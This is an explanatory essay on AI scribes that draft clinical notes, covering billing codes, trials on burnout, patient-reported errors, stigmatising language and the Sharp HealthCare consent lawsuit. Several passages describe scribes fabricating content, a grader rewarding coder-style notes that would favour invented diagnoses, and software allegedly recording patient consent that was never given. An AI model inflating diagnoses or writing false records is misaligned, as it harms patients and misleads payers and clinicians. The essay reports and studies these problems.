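# Whose interests a clinical note serves when a language model writes it

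## What a clinical note is for and how a language model writes one

A clinical note is the written record of one meeting between a patient and a clinician. Most notes begin with the history, which covers the symptoms, past illnesses, drugs and habits the patient reports. Next comes the examination, which records what the clinician finds, including measurements such as blood pressure. Test results usually appear alongside it. The assessment then names the problems and gives the clinician's judgement of each. The plan sets out what happens next, from prescriptions to the date of the next visit. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), a billing booklet from the federal agency that runs Medicare (the US public insurance programme, mainly for people over 65), lists nearly the same contents as the minimum for a proper record. Most of the disagreement over notes concerns the assessment,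 because that is where separate facts become named conditions that other people act on.

Four readers use the note. The next clinician, who is often the same doctor six months later, needs to find out quickly what the last one decided and why. This is already hard. In NCHS's *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates*, a federal survey, 49% of office-based physicians reported that low-value information hindered them "to a great extent" when they searched outside records for something important. The patient reads the note too. By 2024, 95% of US hospitals let patients view clinical notes online, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. A coder, who may be a person or a program, turns the note into standard diagnosis and service codes for the bill. The payer, the insurer or public programme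 that pays the bill, can ask for the note to check that the care took place, the patient needed it and the codes match.

Until recently the clinician typed or dictated all of this. At the start of 2026, about three in ten US physicians used an ambient scribe, software that records the visit and has a language model draft the note from the recording. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, put the share at 29% in a survey that ended in January 2026, up from 20% the previous spring. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found 28% for a slightly wider category, AI that documents "billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes".

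Adoption rates are higher when institutions are counted. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records, had an ambient AI tool or were installing one as of June 2025. If a health system had bought a tool, all its hospitals were counted. Hospital adoption also doesn't show how often clinicians use the tool. In a study of more than 1,800 scribe users that Mass General Brigham reported, only 32% used the software for more than half of their visits. British estimates vary. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 general practitioners were using scribes, whereas *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 respondents, found 14%. Some of the gap is probably due to growth in use, and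 some to who chose to answer.

### From the recording to the claim

The clinician first tells the patient about the software, asks permission and starts recording, usually on a phone. *Patient perspective on AI scribes* (Baum, 2026) offers doctors a sample consent form, but practice varies. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 63% of the British users routinely asked for consent. There is no text to edit yet, but the clinician already shapes the note by what he or she says aloud, because a microphone does not pick up a swollen ankle or a suspicion the clinician doesn't voice.

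Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript. Some products do this live and others after the visit, as *Beyond human ears* explains. Some are built into the electronic record, while others leave the clinician to copy the text into it. The vendor's software controls the transcript. Clinicians can often view it, but they edit at a later stage.

Next, a language model, a program that generates text one likely word after another, turns the transcript into a draft. This step involves the most discretion, because a fifteen-minute conversation runs to about two thousand words and the note may have room for three hundred. The vendor's instructions to the model, the clinic's template and the clinician's own settings all affect what the note includes. Doctors using Epic's scribe can change the format of current and future notes by voice command, such as by asking for the history as a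 bulleted list, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. At Stanford, the scribe studied in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* filled four sections of the record (history, examination, results, and assessment with plan) within minutes of the recording's end.

The two basic errors in a draft are omissions, where the note leaves out something the visit established, and fabrications, where it includes something that did not happen or that nobody said. Many studies call fabrications hallucinations. KFF Health News gives the example of a draft that includes a plan to refer the patient to a neurologist, or to follow up in two weeks, when the doctor may have said neither.

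The clinician then reviews the draft, can change any word, and is legally responsible for the note after signing it. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the Cleveland Clinic's account of its own rollout, describes the same sequence. The signed text is normally fixed, so later corrections are added as dated entries and the original is kept.

The signed note stays in the record for years, but the audio and transcript behind it often do not. Depending on their contract with the clinic, some vendors delete the audio once the note exists, and others keep the audio or transcript for a set period. Lewis (2026), in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, argues that health care needs rules on who controls these recordings before the software becomes compulsory. Control of the recordings affects accuracy as well as privacy, because once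 the audio is gone, nobody can compare the note with what the patient said.

Coding comes after that. The coder cannot rewrite the note but can send the clinician a query, which the clinician can answer with an addition to the note. CMS allows a billing specialist to review the documentation and help choose codes before the claim goes out, as long as the record supports the level billed. The claim carries codes and very little prose, so many payers see the note only if they ask for it, and they can cut payment without seeing it. In downcoding, a payer changes a billed code to a lower-paying one. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) complains that insurers do this with automated rules and without looking at the chart.

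### Three rules that put a price on wording

The first rule concerns office visits, which US doctors bill by visit level. They may choose the level by either their total time on the day or the complexity of the decisions they made. The American Medical Association writes the criteria, and the Industrial Commission of Arizona's *Evaluation and Management Guidelines* (2026) reprint them. Complexity is judged on the problems addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk in the treatment chosen, and a visit qualifies for a level when two of these three reach it. The table gives the main codes for a patient the practice already knows. Its time bands come from *Physician Fee Schedule Payment for Office and Outpatient Evaluation and Management Visits*, guidance from the Medicare claims contractor Palmetto GBA.

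| Code | Time | Problems, for example | Data, for example | Risk, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99212 | 10–19 min | one minor problem | little or none | minimal |
| 99213 | 20–29 min | one stable chronic illness | two tests or outside notes | low |
| 99214 | 30–39 min | one poorly controlled chronic illness, or two stable ones | three tests or outside notes | moderate: managing a prescription drug |
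| 99215 | 40–54 min | an illness that threatens life | three tests or notes, plus the doctor's own reading of a scan | high: deciding on admission to hospital |

The billing level depends heavily on two definitions. "Stable" means at the treatment goal for that patient, so persistently high blood pressure is not stable even if it has not changed in a year and causes no symptoms. A problem counts as "addressed" only if the clinician evaluated or treated it; noting that another professional is managing it is not enough. The length of the history and examination does not affect the level, and CMS tells doctors not to use the volume of documentation to choose it. A note therefore earns no more for being longer, though it can for being more specific. Each code carries a number of relative value units (RVUs), the US measure of the work in a service, which payers convert into money. Holmgren, Fenton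 and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, used RVUs to compare doctors who had adopted scribes with doctors who had not.

For hospital stays, Medicare and many private insurers instead pay a fixed sum that depends on the group the stay falls into. The main diagnosis or operation largely determines the group. A secondary diagnosis, a condition recorded beside the main reason for care, can move the stay into a higher-paying group if it appears on an official list of complications. Coders may not infer a condition from a laboratory value, so writing "hyponatraemia", the medical name for low blood sodium, may raise the payment where "sodium 128" alone would not. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* reports that insurers' analysts have scrutinised such additions and found that more maternity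 stays now carry a code for acute anaemia after blood loss, though many of the women had no transfusion or other treatment for it.

Risk adjustment, the third rule, means paying an insurer or provider more for patients whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Medicare pays private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans a monthly sum for each member, scaled by a score based largely on the diagnoses clinicians recorded the year before. The insurer therefore gains from a fuller record, even though the same company can want fewer diagnoses on the bills it pays. The American Hospital Association accuses insurers of wanting both.

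When doctors are salaried, or a practice receives a fixed sum per enrolled patient, as most British general practices do, the wording of one visit's note rarely changes what anyone earns from that visit. Recorded diagnoses can still have a small effect on funding, because some quality payments and budget formulas count them.

### One visit, four assessments

Suppose a 68-year-old woman on a Medicare Advantage plan sees her usual doctor about her blood pressure. She takes hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, and her home readings average 148/88, above the agreed goal of under 130/80. A blood test from the week before shows a sodium of 133 mmol/L, just below the usual lower limit of 135. Towards the end of the visit, she mentions that she has felt low since her sister died two months ago and that she now drinks two or three glasses of wine most evenings. The doctor asks about thoughts of self-harm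 (she has none), advises her to drink less wine to help her blood pressure, and books a second visit to talk about her mood. The doctor also replaces the diuretic with amlodipine, a different kind of blood-pressure drug, explains that the diuretic has probably lowered her sodium, and orders a repeat test in two weeks. The visit takes fifteen minutes, and the doctor spends another three on the note.

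Here is the assessment as each reader might want it. The words in brackets mark what a sentence can change: the bill, the next clinician's decisions (care), or the patient's standing. Standing means how later staff, insurers or officials regard the patient and how she feels her doctor regards her.

The next clinician:

> Hypertension above goal on hydrochlorothiazide (home average 148/88, goal under 130/80); changed to amlodipine. *(bill, care)* Sodium 133, probably the diuretic, alcohol may contribute; repeat in two weeks. *(care)* Low since sister's death two months ago, no thoughts of self-harm, not yet assessed for depression. *(care, standing)* Wine, two to three glasses most evenings. *(care, standing)* Check sodium before starting an SSRI. *(care)*

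The patient:

> Your blood pressure is still above the goal we agreed, so we have changed your tablet. *(bill, care)* The old tablet has probably lowered the sodium in your blood a little; please have the test again in two weeks. *(care)* You have had a hard time since your sister died, and we will talk about that properly at your next visit. *(standing)* Drinking less wine in the evenings should help your blood pressure. *(care, standing)*

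The coder:

> Essential hypertension, not at treatment goal; hydrochlorothiazide stopped, amlodipine started. *(bill, care)* Hyponatraemia due to diuretic; repeat sodium ordered. *(bill, care)* Depressed mood, new problem, evaluated today; follow-up booked. *(bill, care, standing)* Alcohol use, advised to reduce. *(bill, standing)*

The payer:

> Hypertension above goal, home average 148/88; drug changed. *(bill, care)* Sodium 133 mmol/L; repeat ordered. *(care)* Patient mentioned low mood and alcohol; no diagnosis made, separate visit booked. *(bill, standing)* Total time 18 minutes. *(bill)*

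The bill depends mostly on the opening sentence. This eighteen-minute visit is a 99212 if billed by time but a 99214 if billed by complexity. Blood pressure above goal counts as a poorly controlled chronic illness, and changing a prescription counts as moderate risk, which together meet two of the three elements of complexity. The doctor may use whichever method pays better, and all four versions of the note support the higher code.

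A hurried note can lead to undercoding, which means billing less than the care given would justify. If the note says only "Hypertension follow-up, labs reviewed, medication changed", the coder sees one chronic illness of unknown status, and the safe choice is code 99213. Trainers spend much of their effort on this problem. NIHB's *Coding Session You Should Know* (2026) tells clinicians to write that the patient returns for follow-up "of hypertension and diabetes", not just for follow-up. One analyst quoted by TechTarget suspects that doctors have undercoded for years because of thin notes, poor coding habits or fear of the fraud laws.

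The sentence on mood doesn't change the billing level of this visit, because her blood pressure already justifies it. If her blood pressure and sodium had both been fine, describing the two minutes of conversation about her mood as "new problem, evaluated today" rather than "patient mentioned low mood" might have raised the visit from 99213 to 99214.

Now suppose the draft contains the diagnoses "major depressive disorder, moderate" and "alcohol use disorder, moderate". Either would raise her plan's risk score, but "low mood" and "wine most evenings" would not. The doctor did not assess her for either disorder. Billing on those diagnoses is upcoding, which means billing for a more severe condition or a more complex service than the facts support. The diagnoses can also harm the patient even if Medicare is refunded, because a later doctor or a life insurer may treat them as established.

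Coding intensity is researchers' neutral term for how severe or complex the billed codes make a set of patients or visits appear. McDill (2026) announces a University of Minnesota study of scribes in Medicare nationwide, whose measures include the number of diagnoses per visit and the share of higher-level visits. Coding intensity rises both when doctors stop undercoding and when they start upcoding. The total alone doesn't show which happened, so any increase after doctors start using a scribe is open to dispute.

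For the next clinician, the most harmful change would be leaving out the sodium result. SSRIs, the most common antidepressants, can lower sodium further, so a colleague who sees this woman about her mood and relies on that note could prescribe one and make her seriously ill. The payer has little reason to care whether the note includes the warning about SSRIs, and the coder cannot bill for it.

The version a scribe tends to write depends partly on how its maker scored drafts while building it. A grader is the rule, person or model that scores a draft during training or testing. Reward specification is the choice of what a model is scored on, and so of what it learns to produce. A grader that counted named conditions, each with its status, would score the coder's version highest. A grader that checked every sentence against the transcript would mark down the invented depression, but it would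 also mark down "Check sodium before starting an SSRI". The doctor thought of that but never said it aloud, so it will be in the note only if the doctor types it in.

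## The case for writing the note for the clinician

The warning to check sodium before starting an SSRI earns the practice nothing, and no microphone could have picked it up. Many doctors believe that notes exist to record sentences like this. The American College of Physicians, which represents US specialists in internal medicine, adopted this view as policy. *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015), written for the college, states that the primary purpose of documentation is to support patient care through better communication. It calls for "concise, history-rich notes" that lead to a diagnosis and a plan, and for software that helps clinicians think as they write. In *Physicians must reclaim the medical record* (2018), Masters, a vice-president of the college speaking for himself, urged doctors to make the record once more "a meaningful tool in actually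 caring for patients".

Doctors once wrote notes in their own style, mainly for themselves and colleagues. In 1968 the physician Lawrence Weed argued that they should organise the record around the patient's problems, with an analysis of each, and by the mid-1970s US medical schools taught his method. It made notes longer, but for a clinical reason. The federal billing guidelines of 1995 and 1997 then tied payment to what the doctor had documented, including a required number of examination findings. Before then, a doctor had set the charge for a visit by judging its difficulty or length, and an auditor had little to check it against. Kuhn and colleagues describe doctors caring for the patient and then "backfilling" the note with phrases such as "ten point review of systems was negative". Electronic records made backfilling easy, which was part of the original business case for buying them.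 The college complains that coders and compliance trainers, rather than senior clinicians, came to define a good note.

### Note bloat

Doctors use the term "note bloat" for notes that grow longer with repetitive or unhelpful text. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) measured it in 2.7 million notes from one Oregon medical centre. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. By then clinicians typed 29% of the average note, while templates supplied 56% and copying 15%. In the median follow-up note by the same author, 59% of the text matched the previous note word for word. Notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits. That fits the explanation that billing encourages longer notes, although complicated patients also need more explanation.

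Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, put less of the blame on billing. They searched 104 million notes of every kind from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that half the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. They attribute this to record systems that require a new document from each author at each visit. A fact that stays true, such as the reason for stopping a drug, soon becomes hard to find unless somebody copies it forward. Copying is therefore a sensible response to a bad design, and banning it would scatter the facts across hundreds of notes. But copying also spreads mistakes, and it leaves a doctor who sees ten patients a day with about 85 single-spaced pages to review.

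Both sets of notes end before 2021, when Medicare finished loosening its documentation rules for office visits, so they can't show whether notes have become shorter since then. If Steinkamp and colleagues are right, notes may not have become much shorter.

An AI scribe drafts from the day's conversation, so there is less reason to copy last month's note. Whether the note is shorter or takes less work seems to depend on the setting. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes one emergency department where AI scribe users wrote shorter notes and spent 28% less time on them during shifts. In another, the comparison was with human scribes, a much tougher standard. Doctors with an AI scribe spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section, against 1.8 minutes for doctors with a human scribe.

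### What the trials found

The best evidence for the clinician's case comes from two randomised trials and one large observational study.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that began in November 2024. It randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual practice. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. With Nabla, average writing time fell by 41 seconds a note, from four and a half minutes, but it also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. After adjustment, Nabla reduced writing time by 9.5% compared with usual practice, while the 1.7% reduction with DAX was statistically indistinguishable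 from zero.

Well-being scores improved with both products. On the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, DAX users gained 2.8 points and Nabla users 2.7 relative to the control group. Task load, a measure of how demanding the work feels, fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale with DAX and by 32 with Nabla, though the Nabla result was not quite statistically significant.

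The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller and longer. Researchers randomly assigned 66 practitioners to three groups that started using Abridge's scribe at different times over 24 weeks, with those still waiting serving as the comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale, while professional fulfilment rose by 0.14, too little to meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. It also reports that clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* puts the saving at 30 minutes, but that figure matches the trial's estimate for after-hours work, which was no longer statistically significant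 once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

The Wisconsin team also had professional coders score 6,110 notes, half of them drafted with the scribe, on how well the documentation matched the diagnoses finally billed. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports average scores of 6.87 out of 10 with the scribe and 5.94 without. This is a real improvement in consistency, which matters to anyone who may face an audit, but the coders weren't testing whether patients had the conditions. If the woman with high blood pressure had left with "major depressive disorder, moderate" in both her note and her bill, the two would have matched perfectly whether or not she had the disorder.

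The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, is observational. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions between 2023 and 2025, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. Adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, while other clinicians' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups' changes was 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, a 10% reduction. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes, or 3%, and after-hours work did not change significantly. Because clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt, some of the difference may reflect who volunteered.

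The financial gain was also modest. Adopters saw about half a visit more per week and brought in an estimated $167 more per month at Medicare prices. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that extra visits, higher visit levels or both could explain the increase. The extra visits, about two a month, could account for most of it, so this result is weak evidence that scribes make coding costlier. Wisconsin had a larger gain, from lower spending. As the software spread there after the trial, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes dropped from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann estimate saved $4.4 million.

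Nearly all these results concern the clinician who writes the note, but the college's argument depends at least as much on the clinician who reads it. None of the three studies timed a colleague searching for last month's decision. The Wisconsin study came closest to testing how well notes serve readers. It used an LLM judge (a language model that checks or scores another model's note) to rate a sample of nearly 8,000 notes. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5 and usefulness 4.83. The lowest score, 3.97, was for synthesis, or drawing separate facts together, the quality that doctors who hold this position value most.

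### Why burnout fell further than the hours

Saving a few minutes seems too small a benefit to explain some of the changes in burnout that clinicians report. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), a survey across six health systems, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-institution study, says in RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026) that time savings of this size are unlikely to fully explain such changes.

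The UCLA results support her, because DAX users felt better even though they saved no measurable time. Duke University found something similar when 160 volunteers tried two products in turn. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports that one product saved about three minutes a day more than the other, but burnout fell by about the same amount with both.

The most likely explanation is that a scribe frees up a doctor's attention more than it saves time. A doctor who types during a visit has to listen, decide what matters and remember the rest, all at once. In the six-system survey, the mental load of writing notes improved by 2.6 points on a ten-point scale and the ability to give patients undivided attention improved by 2.1, but the burnout score moved by only 0.5. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Henry Li, an emergency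 physician in Edmonton, says that "cognitive relief" is the biggest benefit. Correcting a draft may also feel easier than writing a note from scratch at the end of the day, even when it takes as long.

How doctors use the saved time could matter too. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spend some of it on test results and patients' messages, work they may value more than typing. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits also saved more time than average, 27 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with about ten for the rest.

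Some of the improvement may have little to do with the software, because doctors know whether they have a scribe. UCLA recruited physicians through emails and their leaders' referrals, so many probably hoped for relief, and people who hope for relief tend to report it. Volunteers assigned to the control group may have answered a little more negatively out of disappointment. The six-system survey had no control group, and 40% of those who enrolled did not complete both questionnaires. If those who disliked the scribe were more likely to drop out, the survey overstates its benefit. Randomisation protects the UCLA and Wisconsin results from some of these problems, but it doesn't remove the effect of doctors' expectations.

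A survey taken after one month, or even six, cannot show whether clinicians stay in their jobs or whether their patients do better. The relief clinicians get from AI scribes may also depend on what their employers do next. Voigt (2026) argues that the pressures behind the paperwork, such as the pressure to see more patients in less time, will take a new form once the scribe takes over the paperwork. In an early sign of this, a research director quoted in Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* hears from health-system executives that their clinicians love the tools, but that the executives now "need to see the money".

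### Is writing the note part of the thinking?

Voigt's deeper objection is to the idea that a doctor can separate writing a note from the thinking it records. The Medical Republic's *Does using AI change how doctors think?* recounts that Weed's format encouraged doctors to show their reasoning on the page. To write an assessment, a doctor must decide which problem comes first, say how the others relate to it, and commit to an explanation. Trying to do this exposes gaps in the reasoning. The doctor in the blood-pressure visit might well have connected low sodium with a future antidepressant only when writing the two problems down one after the other. If a fluent assessment is already on the screen, she has less opportunity to make the connection, and nothing in the draft shows that she missed it.

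*Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in *The Lancet*, argues that the companies selling scribes treat the note as a factual record that software can capture, when it has always been a place for clinical reasoning too. In *AI Scribes, Efficiency, and Professional Meaning*, Stein worries about the effect on doctors as well as on diagnosis. Stein writes that "signing off on a polished narrative is not the same as constructing it", and that a scribe may relieve fatigue while eroding the sense of ownership that makes the work worth doing.

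Defenders can reply that doctors had largely stopped composing notes before scribes arrived. Templates and copying already supplied 70% of the text in Oregon. Chen (2026) cites a review in which electronic notes often failed to capture how a patient's problems, treatments and goals fit together, so the practice that critics want to protect already had problems. This reply is only partly convincing, because the 30% that doctors still typed probably included much of the assessment, where composing matters.

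Another common reply is that scribes resemble older forms of help. Li likens them to dictation, and Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, likens them to a medical student who writes the note for the doctor to correct. Dictation is a poor comparison because a doctor who dictates still chooses every word. The student is a better one, since doctors have long delegated some drafting without anyone concluding that they had stopped thinking. A doctor can also reason aloud by explaining the assessment to the patient while the software records it, or can turn the scribe off for that section and type three lines. A doctor who isn't typing may also notice more in the room.

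The trials cannot settle this, because none of them tested diagnostic judgement. They do provide some evidence on Stein's worry about meaning. In Wisconsin, fulfilment rose slightly over the 24 weeks, and nearly all of the ten participants interviewed afterwards said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software. Seven were very positive about the scribe, and the other three described mixed experiences that were improving. But ten interviews is a small sample, and a loss of skill or ownership could take years to appear.

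The objection is strongest for trainees, who learn to reason partly by writing notes that a senior doctor then corrects. In the five-institution study, residents (doctors still in specialist training) who adopted a scribe saved about 95 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, far more than any other group. Only 37 residents adopted one, so the figure is rough. But if writing notes does build judgement, residents are giving up the most practice even though they have the most to learn. Rotenstein and colleagues call for research on how scribes affect their learning.

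### Is a satisfied clinician evidence of a good note?

The other objection is that a draft can save a doctor a great deal of mental effort and still contain an error. The UCLA physicians whose burnout scores improved also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies turned up "occasionally", most commonly omissions or wrong pronouns. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* describes a separate study in which human-written notes scored higher than AI drafts, so popularity with users is a poor guide to quality.

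The usual answer is that the clinician corrects the draft before signing it. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician, told Glauser that his scribe once recorded a patient who had two drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol, and that he corrected the error immediately. This answer works for errors the clinician notices, but the three studies did not measure how many errors clinicians miss.

The clinician's review works least well for omissions. Haque could spot a false statement about alcohol because he saw it on the screen and it contradicted his memory. Had the draft for the blood-pressure visit left out the sodium result, the doctor would have had to remember it unprompted at the end of a busy clinic. If she forgot, she would have finished just as early, felt just as relieved, and given the same answers to a burnout survey.

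## The case for writing the note for the patient

If the doctor in the blood-pressure visit signs a note without the sodium result, the patient is the only other person who knows that they discussed it, and her health is at risk. People who would put the patient's interests ahead of everyone else's argue from facts like these. The note is about her, and for years new doctors will read it and form a view of her before she speaks to them.

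In the US she also has a right to read it. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* explains that the 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law, requires providers to give patients their notes online, in real time and for free. The rule took effect in April 2021 and has a few exceptions, such as when there is a risk of physical harm. A doctor who once wrote for colleagues now has to assume that the patient may read the note the same day.

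The best-known advocates of this position are the researchers behind OpenNotes, a movement that began in 2010 with a trial involving 20,000 patients. By the time Bell, Delbanco and colleagues published *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (2020), more than 44 million Americans could read their notes. They argue that reading notes helps patients remember tests and referrals, and that patients know things clinicians don't, such as what happened between visits. On this view, patients should check the record as well as read it. One person in their survey also thought patients should "be able to write the same note about their appointment" so that later readers could compare the two.

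### The mistakes patients find

Bell and colleagues ran that survey in 2017 at three health systems, based in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington State. They invited 136,815 patients, of whom 29,656 replied. Of these, 22,889 had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors. Among these readers, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had at some point found something they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling and typing errors. Of those 4,830, 32.4% rated the worst mistake they had found as somewhat serious and 9.9% as very serious. About 9% of all the note readers therefore reported a mistake they considered at least somewhat serious, including 2% who considered it very serious.

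Patients judged for themselves whether a mistake was serious, and nobody checked their answers against the charts. Some patients were probably disputing a diagnosis that was correct. Only about one in five of those invited replied, and people who had found an error had more reason to reply. The question also covered every note a patient had ever read, so the figure isn't an error rate per note. Among patients who had read only one note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more.

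Of the 356 very serious mistakes that the researchers could classify, 28% concerned a diagnosis, 24% the medical history, and 14% drugs or allergies. The descriptions of the mistakes are more persuasive than the percentages. One patient's note listed a lung cancer the patient had never had. Another patient found an infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. In *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, a patient in mental health care describes a note that recorded years of suicidal thoughts, "which is not true at all".

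Several of the complaints were about symptoms that the doctor had left out or denied. A pianist who had made an appointment because of hand pain read that there had been no complaint of it. Another patient had reported difficulty breathing for more than three months, yet every note described normal breathing. A patient is well placed to notice such errors because she remembers why she came, but she can't notice every error. The woman with high blood pressure would see that her note left out her sister's death, but she has no reason to know that the note should warn a colleague about SSRIs.

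Patients with more education are also more likely to report mistakes. Among readers with a master's or doctoral degree, 25.6% reported one, compared with 12% of those who had not gone beyond high school. It's unlikely that the second group's notes had half as many mistakes, so a system that relied on patients to correct their records would do most for the people who already manage their care best. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, want health systems to tell patients how to correct their records without making them feel that catching errors is their job.

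Doctors wrote all of these notes before language models could draft them, so the survey can't show whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes, only that the older notes set a low standard.

### Words that pass judgement

An accurate note can still do harm through its wording. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* describes stigmatising language as wording that labels patients as different, blames them or suggests that they are dangerous. Its examples include "substance abusers", "noncompliant" and "combative". The study found such language in about one in 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review, cites a study in which notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing stigmatising wording or phrases that cast doubt on the patient's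 account.

Some of the words that offend patients are ordinary medical shorthand. A note that a patient "denies" chest pain usually means only that she answered no. *Among pregnant patients with substance use disorder stigmatizing language in clinical notes* (Levander, 2026) summarises a survey in which 72% of respondents took "denies" as a sign that the clinician did not believe the patient, and 63% took quotation marks the same way. Patients who saw stigma in their notes were also less willing to disclose substance use. A conventional note on the blood-pressure visit would say that the woman "denies suicidal ideation". If she answered a difficult question honestly and reads that as an accusation, she may say less next time.

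Later clinicians also react to a note's wording. Researchers test this by giving doctors or students different versions of a note about the same fictional patient. *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues) reports a randomised trial on the question. According to *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), this research shows that physicians who read a stigmatising note are more likely to disregard objective facts and to treat the patient less aggressively.

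Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found the same tendency in language models. They wrote fictional cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 neutral phrases in each with stigmatising ones. They kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same. A man who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note was "insisting" on his pain in the stigmatising one. All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, leaned towards less intensive care after reading the stigmatising versions. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the recommendations, and each increase in the number of sentences shifted them further. Wording that expressed doubt harmed the treatment recommendations most. Changing the patient's race, age or gender had far less effect than changing the wording.

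The experiment scores more care as better care, which is debatable, since a patient with a painful knee doesn't always need both a scan and a surgeon. But the medical facts were the same in both versions of the note, so the recommendation should have been the same too, whatever the right recommendation was. Having the models reason for longer reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and having them first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. As hospitals begin to use models to summarise old records, one doctor's irritated phrase can influence both the model and the next doctor.

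Language models learn from text that people wrote, so scribes could easily repeat its prejudices. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of notes drafted by two commercial scribes at the University of California, Irvine, with the versions that clinicians finalised. At least one of 251 stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians introduced a new term in 5,453 sections and removed one from 3,307. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They also added "apparently" 853 times, though it was too rare in the drafts to rank among the 30 most frequent terms.

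The list is crude. "Control" and "believes" account for just over half of the matches in the drafts, and "control" can appear in harmless phrases such as "blood pressure control". So the share of drafts that would offend a patient is probably well below 21%. The change from draft to final version is better evidence, because the same list applies to both, and it suggests that the scribes were slightly more neutral than the doctors who edited their drafts. The study has no comparison with notes written without a scribe, so it can't show that scribes have made the record kinder overall.

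Billing may explain some of the added words better than attitude does. Clinicians added "uncontrolled" 333 times and removed it 96 times, and they added "morbid obesity" 100 times and removed it 10 times. An uncontrolled illness supports a higher visit level, and morbid obesity is a formal diagnosis that a coder can use. Zhou and colleagues did not examine why clinicians made their edits, but if billing was the reason, the coder prefers words in these cases that the patient would rather not read.

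### The Sharp HealthCare case

In July 2025 Jose Saucedo visited a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare, a large San Diego health system. He says he learned that an AI scribe had recorded the visit only when he read his note. That November he filed a proposed class action, which de Marco (2025) describes in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. The complaint alleges that Sharp began using Abridge's scribe in April 2025 without telling patients, and that the software automatically wrote in their charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". According to the complaint, when Saucedo contacted the clinic, staff apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file might stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

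California generally requires everyone in such a conversation to agree before it is recorded, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Saucedo is asking for damages, proper consent in future, and corrections to the medical records.

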